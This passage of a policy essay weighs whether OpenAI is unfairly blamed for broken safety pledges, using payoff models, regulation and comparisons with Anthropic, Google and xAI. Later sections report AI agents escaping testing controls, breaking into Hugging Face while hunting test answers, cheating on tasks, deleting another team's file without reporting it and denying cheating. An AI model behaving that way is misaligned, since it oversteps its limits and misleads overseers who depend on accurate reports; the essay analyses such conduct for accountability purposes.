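OpenAI has an understandable reason to avoid such admissions. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 people, in which participants penalized speakers who said "It is sometimes okay to lie," and acted on that view, more than hypocrites who condemned all lying. This is compatible with the finding about honest hypocrites, because they keep the standard and admit that they fall short of it, while the people who defended some lies were asking for a lower standard. Altman's remark about other businesses sounded more like a request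 for a lower standard, which may be why it was received badly. He would probably have done better to say that AI does demand unusual integrity and then name a promise OpenAI had failed to keep.

### The same-ideal test

A fair critic can check for the bias by asking whether they would still judge OpenAI this way if they held the developer they are comparing it with to the same ideal.

One complaint against OpenAI is that it removed the limits on its investors' profits. If the objection is that nobody should make unlimited money from AGI, it also applies to Meta, whose shareholders never had a limit. A critic who is angry only with OpenAI on these grounds is judging OpenAI as a charity without applying any standard to Meta. However, critics can fairly single out OpenAI over Altman's assurance to Congress that the caps were binding, unless Meta gave a similar assurance and abandoned it.

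For the complaint about compute, the test's result also depends on which ideal the critic uses. If the ideal is to give alignment a fifth of a company's chips, and OpenAI gave 2 percent while a competitor gave 1 percent, both fell far short and the competitor did worse. A critic can't use that ideal to show that OpenAI neglected safety more. But if the ideal is that a company shouldn't leave its researchers waiting for chips that it has no plan to provide, OpenAI may well fail the test while the competitor passes.

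A developer that promises nothing will pass any test about promises, so OpenAI's defenders might say that this test is rigged. But critics should judge safety work separately, and making no promises doesn't help a developer there.

Judging two developers together also seems to reduce the harsher blame. In Newman and Cain's experiment about the volunteer, a third group read both versions. They rated the man's morality about equally in each, at 5.11 and 5.33, and recognized that he did more good at the shelter.

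Comparing real companies is harder because outsiders know much more about OpenAI. A lawsuit made its founders' emails public, and about half a dozen people told a reporter about the Superalignment team's budget. If nobody has described a competitor's alignment budget in the same detail, a critic should record that competitor's result as unknown, not as a pass.

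## Whether punishing broken pledges discourages new ones

Blaming OpenAI more than its competitors could do harm even if a fair comparison supports it. If breaking a pledge draws more criticism than making no pledge, a prudent company will promise nothing, or make promises so vague that nobody can prove it broke them. Developers that watched OpenAI take years of criticism over its pledge of 20 percent of its compute may have decided never to promise a specific figure.

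Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies do about safety, objected when someone suggested a website to shame companies that backtrack. He said it would discourage substantive commitments that outsiders could check. He also thought that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any.

Punishing broken pledges plausibly tends to discourage new ones, but that general tendency doesn't apply to a company that makes pledges for publicity and keeps almost none of them.

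### What a pledge is worth when breaking it is free

The reply to Stein-Perlman is that a developer gets much of the benefit of a pledge on the day it makes it. Researchers apply for jobs, journalists write friendly articles and legislators worry less. If a developer isn't penalized for breaking the pledge later, it can have all this whether or not it means to keep its word, and people can't tell from the pledge which developers are sincere.

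A small example shows how the objection and the reply are related. Suppose a pledge brings a developer trust, staff and goodwill worth 10, while silence brings 0. Keeping the pledge reduces that gain by 6 for a careful developer. It would reduce it by 12 for a careless one, which would therefore never keep the pledge. A developer that breaks its pledge receives a penalty, *P*, and ends up with 10 − *P*. Suppose also that one time in five, an unforeseen event forces the careful developer to break a pledge it meant to keep.

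If the careful developer pledges and tries to keep its word, it can expect

0.8 × (10 − 6) + 0.2 × (10 − *P*) = 5.2 − 0.2*P*.

This is better than breaking the pledge on purpose if *P* is above 6, and better than silence if *P* is below 26. The careless developer pledges and breaks its word until *P* reaches 10, when silence becomes the better choice.

| Penalty for breach | Careful developer | Careless developer |
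|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Pledges, then breaks its word | Pledges, then breaks its word |
| 6 to 10 | Pledges and tries to keep its word | Pledges, then breaks its word |
| 10 to 26 | Pledges and tries to keep its word | Stays silent |
| Above 26 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Stein-Perlman's objection is right about penalties above 26, and the reply is right about penalties below 10. When the penalty is between 10 and 26, only the careful developer pledges, so people can tell from a pledge that the developer is careful.

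Leniency can also discourage honest pledges. If everyone breaks their word, people eventually stop rewarding pledges, and the goodwill a pledge earns falls from 10 units. Once it drops below 6, a developer that keeps its word gives up more than it gains, so it has no reason to pledge either.

The highest penalty that careful developers will tolerate depends on how likely they are to break a pledge through bad luck. In general, it is (*G* − (1 − *q*)*C*)/*q*, where *G* is the gain from pledging, *C* the cost of keeping the pledge and *q* the chance of an unavoidable breach. If *q* rises from one in five to one in two, the limit falls from 26 to 14. Harsh penalties are therefore most likely to discourage promises about a distant and uncertain future, such as the stop-and-assist clause. They are less likely to discourage a promise to set aside chips a company already has.

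Secrecy is a bigger problem. Suppose outsiders discover only a quarter of the breaches that developers hide. The careless developer hides its breaches, so its expected penalty is only a quarter of the full one, and it keeps pledging until the full penalty reaches 40. A careful developer that always admits its breaches faces the full penalty every time and stops pledging at 26. If both face the same penalty, one high enough to stop the careless developer from pledging will also stop the careful one.

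Critics can avoid this problem by penalizing a hidden breach more than one the developer admits. With a penalty of 20 for an admitted breach and 60 for a hidden one, the careless developer loses by pledging whether it admits the breach or hides it, while the careful one still gains 5.2 − 4, or 1.2. This is a good reason to be gentler with a company that announces early that it can't keep a promise than with one that later pretends it promised something else.

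Suppose a developer can also get goodwill worth 3 from a vague pledge that requires nothing of it and that nobody could show to be broken. The careful developer switches to the vague pledge when the penalty for breaking a specific one exceeds 11, because 5.2 − 0.2*P* then drops below 3. The careless developer switches at 7. The useful range of penalties therefore shrinks from 10–26 to 7–11. People who applaud vague pledges thus share responsibility with people who punish breaches when specific pledges disappear.

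These numbers are invented, and critics don't set the penalty together. But the example shows that "blame discourages pledges" is an argument only against blame that is very large, that ignores bad luck, or that spares companies that make vague pledges or none.

There is little evidence about where real penalties fall. The Superalignment team's complaints became public in May 2024, and about nine months later several companies published safety frameworks around the time of a summit in Paris. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. OpenAI's bad publicity evidently didn't stop its competitors from making commitments. However, governments were pressing for these frameworks, and a framework can be much less definite than a pledge of a fifth of a company's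 chips.

Wildeford also gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. In Wildeford's view, companies that do this face minimal immediate repercussions, and perhaps none if nobody works to hold them to account. If that is typical, the penalty for many broken pledges is still too small to be useful, and critics could be harsher before they discouraged companies from making new ones.

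### A race in which promises are optional

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study a similar problem, whether it is better to punish all unsafe conduct or only that of developers that had promised to be safe.

Two developers race toward a powerful AI product over about 100 rounds. A developer that acts safely pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while one that acts unsafely pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example. The two developers split an income of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins 10,000, which they share if they tie. But a developer that has been acting unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

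With a 60 percent risk of disaster, the formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Other developer acts safely | Other developer acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Acts safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Acts unsafely | 61 | 31 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by acting unsafely, whatever the other does. Both therefore act unsafely and get 31 each, when they could have had 51. With a 10 percent risk, two unsafe developers get 69 each, so in the model speed is worth the danger. The dilemma exists when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, unsafe development is best for everyone in the model, and above it developers learn to be safe without outside pressure.

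Han and colleagues then let the developers make a commitment before the race. Each can offer to act safely in every round, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. This gives five strategies:

- commit, act safely if the other developer also commits, and never punish
- commit, act safely if the other developer also commits, and punish a partner that cheats
- commit, then act unsafely
- refuse to commit, but act safely anyway
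- refuse to commit, and act unsafely

The punisher slows the cheat down but may lose some speed itself. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. In both versions, a developer that refused to commit can act unsafely without being punished, which Han and colleagues call "honest" unsafe behavior. To see which strategies would last, they simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try something new.

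When the risk was low, most players refused to commit and acted unsafely. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy was to commit, keep the commitment and punish cheats. When the risk was high, most players acted safely without committing. In each case, the players' behavior was close to the best for the group, as defined in the model.

Punishing only those who broke commitments did better than punishing all unsafe conduct in two situations. When the risk was low and punishment slowed the offender a lot but the punisher only a little, punishing all unsafe conduct suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial in the model. When the risk was moderate and punishment slowed both players equally, punishing all unsafe conduct still left a lot of it, and optional commitments reduced it. Players who offered to commit raced unsafely against anyone who refused, so refusing brought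 no advantage. The safety results were similar in a variant where these players acted safely even against those who refused.

This counts against the simplest form of Stein-Perlman's objection. The players knew they could be punished for breaking a commitment and were free to refuse one, yet many still committed because doing so secured the other side's restraint. This result depended on enforcement. When punishment was inefficient, some cheats survived, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheats' public reputation as a remedy, which is roughly what OpenAI's critics are doing.

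The model also has an advantage for regulators, who only need to know who made which optional commitments. To punish all unsafe conduct sensibly, they would have to know how dangerous a technology is before anyone has used it much.

But the model is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because when disaster strikes in it, the reckless developer loses its winnings and nobody outside the race is hurt. If bystanders could die, two developers that were content with a 10 percent risk would be endangering other people, and their honesty about it would not be a good reason to leave them alone. The case for sparing honest risk-takers is therefore weakest for the systems that OpenAI's pledges were about.

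OpenAI's pledges also differ from the commitments in the model. The players promise each other the same thing, while OpenAI promised compute and future restraint to the public and got no promise in return. Players break a commitment by clearly choosing to act unsafely, whereas people still dispute what OpenAI promised. The players also gain no staff or donations by committing, so the model leaves out people outside the race whom a false promise might mislead. And a few giant companies, each with its own plans, may not behave like 100 players who copy one another. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two racers, although in their earlier work the range in which developers chose safety on their own disappeared as the number of racers grew.

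### Scoring that doesn't reward silence

Critics could avoid making silence look good by changing how they score companies. Someone proposed to Stein-Perlman a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing that companies ought to do. A cell would be green if the company does it, orange if it only promised to, and black if it never promised, so a broken promise would rank above silence.

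Suppose there are ten safety measures that every developer should take, and three companies with different records.

| Company | Promised | Did | Broken promises | Colored table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 green, 2 orange, 2 black |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 green, 9 black |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 green, 9 orange |

A website that listed only broken promises would rank B first, although A did six times as much. The colored table correctly puts A first, but it also ranks C above B, although C did no more than B and misled people about nine measures. B could catch up with C in the table by promising nine more measures and doing none of them.

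C's higher rank makes sense while its promises are not yet due, because its staff and the press can hold it to them and it may yet deliver. The higher rank makes much less sense once the deadlines have passed or people have acted on the promises, because a false promise may by then have done more harm than silence. OpenAI's compute pledge, which by Leike's account helped to keep researchers at the company, should not earn a permanent orange.

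Adding two more colors to the table could solve most of this. A promise would be orange only until it was due. If the company broke it but admitted this in time for people to change their plans, the promise could then turn black, the same as silence, so that a company that made an honest attempt would rank no lower than one that had promised nothing. If the company hid the broken promise, or people were worse off for having believed it, the promise would turn red and rank below black. Companies would still have a reason to pledge, but an empty pledge could lower their ranking.

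Stein-Perlman thought the colored table was an improvement but doubted that it was worth much effort. He wrote that nearly all commitments were too weak or vague to compare, and that statements about the future are easy to make. He worried less about companies clearly breaking their commitments than about companies keeping weak ones while being unsafe. He is right that conduct matters more for safety, but a record of promises helps people decide whether to believe the next one. AI Lab Watch kept such a record on a page that did not affect its safety scorecard.

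The site also advised developers on making promises they could keep. A company already doing something good should announce and demonstrate it, so that it can get credit for an action and not only for an intention. It should distinguish its plans from binding commitments. If a measure would be expensive and useless for one company to take alone, the company should commit to taking it once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explain how they could give that assurance.

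In the payoff example, a conditional promise lowers the chance of an unavoidable breach, so careful developers can accept a stiffer penalty. But a company could choose conditions that never come true. The stop-and-assist clause shows how easily this happens when the company also judges whether the conditions are met, which is why the advice to spell out what would count as assurance matters.

### How the law changes the choice

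Laws against deception may further discourage safety pledges, because a developer that says nothing about safety is hard to accuse of lying about it. If a developer advertises careful testing and then cuts corners, a regulator can take action against it, and so may its shareholders if it is publicly traded.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC asked for marketing materials and documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that it planned to make top executives testify. The subpoenas were part of an investigation that had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi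 also reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

A subpoena requests evidence and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The request for marketing materials does suggest that the FTC wants to compare what the companies said with what they did. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices, so a company can't be sure of avoiding action by making no public claims.

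California's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face led the state to sue OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegations of deception depend on OpenAI's assurances, but the state could bring its claim that the testing is a public nuisance against a developer that had never promised anything. No court has decided either claim.

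Deception law also usually separates honest failures from false promises better than general anger does, because a company that sincerely made a promise and later failed to keep it has not necessarily deceived anyone. In the payoff example, this would lower the penalty for the careful developer's bad luck and keep it high for the careless developer's false promise. But consumer protection law mainly protects customers, so it may not cover a researcher who changed careers because of a compute pledge without buying anything.

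Another lawsuit filed in November shows how a court case could discourage candor as well as promises. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, alleging that all of them are developing technology they can't control. The groups treat the developers alike, whatever they pledged, but support their case with the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." A cautious lawyer might advise executives to stop giving such estimates. If they stopped, the public would lose a valuable source of information about the danger.

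### SB 53 and the end of silence

California has dealt with the problem more directly by requiring large developers to publish their safety policies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

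AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces a law that requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it runs internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with the framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

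A large developer therefore can't avoid the penalty for breaking its word by saying nothing. This makes the disincentive objection much weaker, at least for the subjects that a framework has to cover. The objection still applies to voluntary pledges, such as offering a fifth of a company's compute or promising to stop competing, because a company that fears blame can refuse to go beyond the legal minimum.

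Voluntary pledges helped make this law possible. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all reported consistently enough. Wildeford describes the same route from voluntary practice to regulation in aviation, and adds that courts may use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent. A developer that makes a sensible pledge may therefore raise the standard for competitors that made none, which gives it a reason to pledge even if it expects close scrutiny.

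Developers can easily avoid being held to a strict framework under SB 53. They can write one so general that it would be difficult to violate, or weaken it later, as long as they publish the change and their reasons in time. Developers do revise their policies, as Anthropic did in 2026. The law punishes them for weakening a framework secretly but lets them do it openly, which is sensible if critics then read the reasons and judge them.

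The fines are small. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to another analysis for the Legislature. OpenAI lost around $13.5 billion in one quarter, or about $1 million every ten minutes. Unless violations add up quickly, fines this small will influence a frontier developer mainly through the embarrassment they cause.

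SB 53 also didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, the incident most people would have expected it to cover. The state concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, as Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

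California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and the title page of its November complaint against OpenAI cites unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. Enforcement may increase, since New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026) and New York's attorney general set up a unit for AI cases in November (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit*, 2026).

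Much now depends on how much detail regulators demand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing the law. If the state accepts general statements of concern, careful and careless developers will publish much the same document, but if it requires thresholds and dates, companies will have to make promises specific enough for others to tell when they break them.

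## How other developers' pledges and conduct compare

OpenAI's main competitors have made safety pledges too, so a fair comparison has to look at how much each company promised and how much of that it has kept. Google, Meta and Anthropic joined OpenAI in making eight commitments to the White House in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

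### Which pledges resemble OpenAI's

| What OpenAI did | Closest equivalent elsewhere | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a charitable mission | Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust | Still in place |
| Promised to stop competing and assist | Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Accepted a safety funder's money and director | Anthropic's support from the safety community | Continues, though some supporters have lost trust |
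| Pledged 20 percent of its compute | No pledge of a fixed share | |

Anthropic is the closest match on three of the four. No competitor appears to have promised a definite share of its compute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make a similar pledge by committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, but Anthropic has not done so.

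Google's nearest equivalent is older, dating from its purchase of DeepMind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers and sold DeepMind to Google, which had promised an ethics board, and that Google then broke its promises about the board. If he is right, DeepMind's founders have a strong complaint against Google, because they gave up money in return for the promise.

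xAI made a very precise promise and broke it within a week, by Gallagher's account. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

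Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

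OpenAI had a similar dispute that month. It rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behavior for a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

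Gallagher gives no example involving Meta. Meta may have kept its promises, or it may have promised too little for anyone to find a violation. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind these findings, looks for violations, so its cases are not a representative sample of the companies' conduct. But they make it hard to argue that OpenAI is unusually careless about its testing rules, since Google and xAI interpreted theirs just as loosely.

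### Anthropic's promise to halt

Anthropic's promise is the closest parallel to OpenAI's because keeping it could also have meant losing most of the company's business. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release.

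The promise always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used this exception, Anthropic would have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

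On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

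Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't make AI safe by stopping. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change.

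- The thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and better models had appeared by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
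- The highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's grant, now works at Anthropic and led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he adds that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. That created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before that happened.

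Some of these reasons are better than others. Uncertainty about a threshold is a good reason to rewrite it, but a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous could still pause. Anthropic had allowed for reckless competitors from the beginning, so competition was not a new circumstance. And a competitor's speed doesn't make Anthropic's own models safer, so the promise still had a purpose. However, the promise was also meant to encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, and Anthropic could fairly say that this had mostly failed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks within months, but no law required a pause.

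Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. Karnofsky compares the new goals to aiming for a personal best instead of a world record, on the grounds that people try harder when they think they can succeed.

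One of Anthropic's new promises nearly reverses OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious project got close to AGI first. Anthropic promises to delay its most powerful models as needed if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong case that they are safe. Neither condition would be met in an evenly matched race. Anthropic would then have to delay only if all its competitors with comparable models had shown strong safety measures and it hadn't yet matched them.

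### Who relied on Anthropic's promise

Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy. On Scanlon's account of promising, a speaker who gives such a warning at the outset makes a weaker commitment. But Anthropic's employees seem to have told people something stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast," like Ulysses tied so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

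Hubinger has since said he meant only that Anthropic had drawn clear lines, not that it would never move them. A reader could easily have missed this distinction. Karnofsky accepts that people got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

The promise also seems to have helped Anthropic hire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether the company had used it to recruit people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that the policy had "definitely played some role," though talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He also wrote that he and others had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were and that this deserved criticism.

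A separate complaint concerns what Anthropic said about the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Anthropic seems never to have published such a promise, and it now makes some of the most capable models in the world. Mowshowitz thinks the company knew people were making career decisions based on this understanding and did nothing to correct it. Without a published promise, it is hard to establish what anyone was entitled to expect.

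These complaints are very similar to those of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI because of its compute pledge. The main difference is how the companies went back on their word. Anthropic says it withdrew its promise before it had to keep it, and it explained why. OpenAI reportedly refused its researchers the chips they were waiting for, then told senators that the pledge had always been broader. People considering a job at Anthropic after February 2026 could therefore take the change into account, but those who had already joined could not get back the jobs they had turned down.

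Anthropic drew less attention to some earlier changes. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards, which it first activated that month, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It recorded both changes in the policy's changelog. By July 2026 it had issued four more versions, according to a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, but it makes the policy's current wording a poor basis for planning a career.

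Anthropic also limited what the law can hold it to. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a separate framework for complying with the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the company can change its detailed promises most freely.

### Similar missions, different duties

Missions are an even weaker basis for singling out OpenAI, because its competitors describe theirs in similar terms. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the missions of three developers. Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity," Anthropic's legal purpose refers to humanity's "long-term benefit," and OpenAI's Charter says its primary duty is to humanity. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen write that safety concerns also lay behind xAI's corporate structure.

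Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asks whether AI companies' legal form affects their conduct. Google's parent company is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has changed its form twice, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favor of financial interest.

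This conclusion is too sweeping. Mowshowitz is very critical of Anthropic's reversal but credits the company with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War. Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal form, since they differ in age, size and source of funding. Google can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses, whereas Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and depends more on investors.

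Even so, the report is useful evidence that other developers also promised to serve humanity and then pursued profit. OpenAI remains distinctive because its charitable mission has legal force.

Stock market listings may change this. In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the report, Lévesque (2026) predicts that listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But listing also subjects companies to stricter disclosure rules and lets shareholders pressure them. Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not, so investors currently have better legal means of holding Anthropic to its public statements.

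### OpenAI's record on the White House commitments

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from promises that several companies made together. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had made eight such commitments. They used a detailed rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent, or about 50 percent without OpenAI.

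The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a system. They averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. A company that publishes a great deal can also score well without being especially safe. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify.

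OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this result against the claim that its promises are generally less reliable than its competitors'. Among companies that made the same promises and were judged by the same people, OpenAI showed the most evidence of keeping its word. But the rubric doesn't cover the charitable mission, the stop-and-assist clause, the trust that came with Open Philanthropy's grant or the compute pledge, so OpenAI could score well and still have unmet obligations in those areas. The study also can't compare OpenAI with xAI, which never made the commitments.

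### What cheating rates show

OpenAI also does well on the newest comparison of how AI models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

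The table compares some of the results with an earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted the attempts in which they broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported most of the Gray Swan figures, and 茄子's *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (2026) reported the institute's figures.

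| Test | Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
| UK institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
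| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

In July all three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models, but in December OpenAI had the lowest rate of all. One ranking is therefore a poor basis for judging a company. Google's two results also differed widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The July and December tests were different and covered different models, so they don't prove that OpenAI improved.

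Small-scale cheating is still worth measuring. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such a model is likely to cause worse trouble when more is at stake. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Cheating can go as far as the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

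A low rate therefore suggests that a developer has trained a particular model well. It is weak evidence of whether the developer keeps its promises, because a company's models can behave well or badly whether or not the company is honest. Outsiders also can't rely on asking models whether they cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the five models in the UK test would not admit to it.

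### One standard set by danger

Some people think the standard a developer is held to should depend on how much harm its systems could do, not on who the developer is or what it promised.

Other dangerous industries already work roughly like this. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on Anthropic's reversal, cites aircraft, high-risk medical devices and nuclear reactors, which all need outside review before use. American carmakers mostly certify their own cars, but a regulator can investigate defects and force a recall. None of these regulators sets a lower standard for manufacturers that never claimed to care about safety.

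Anthropic's recommendations for the industry show what such a standard might look like for AI. What a developer must prove depends on what its model can do:

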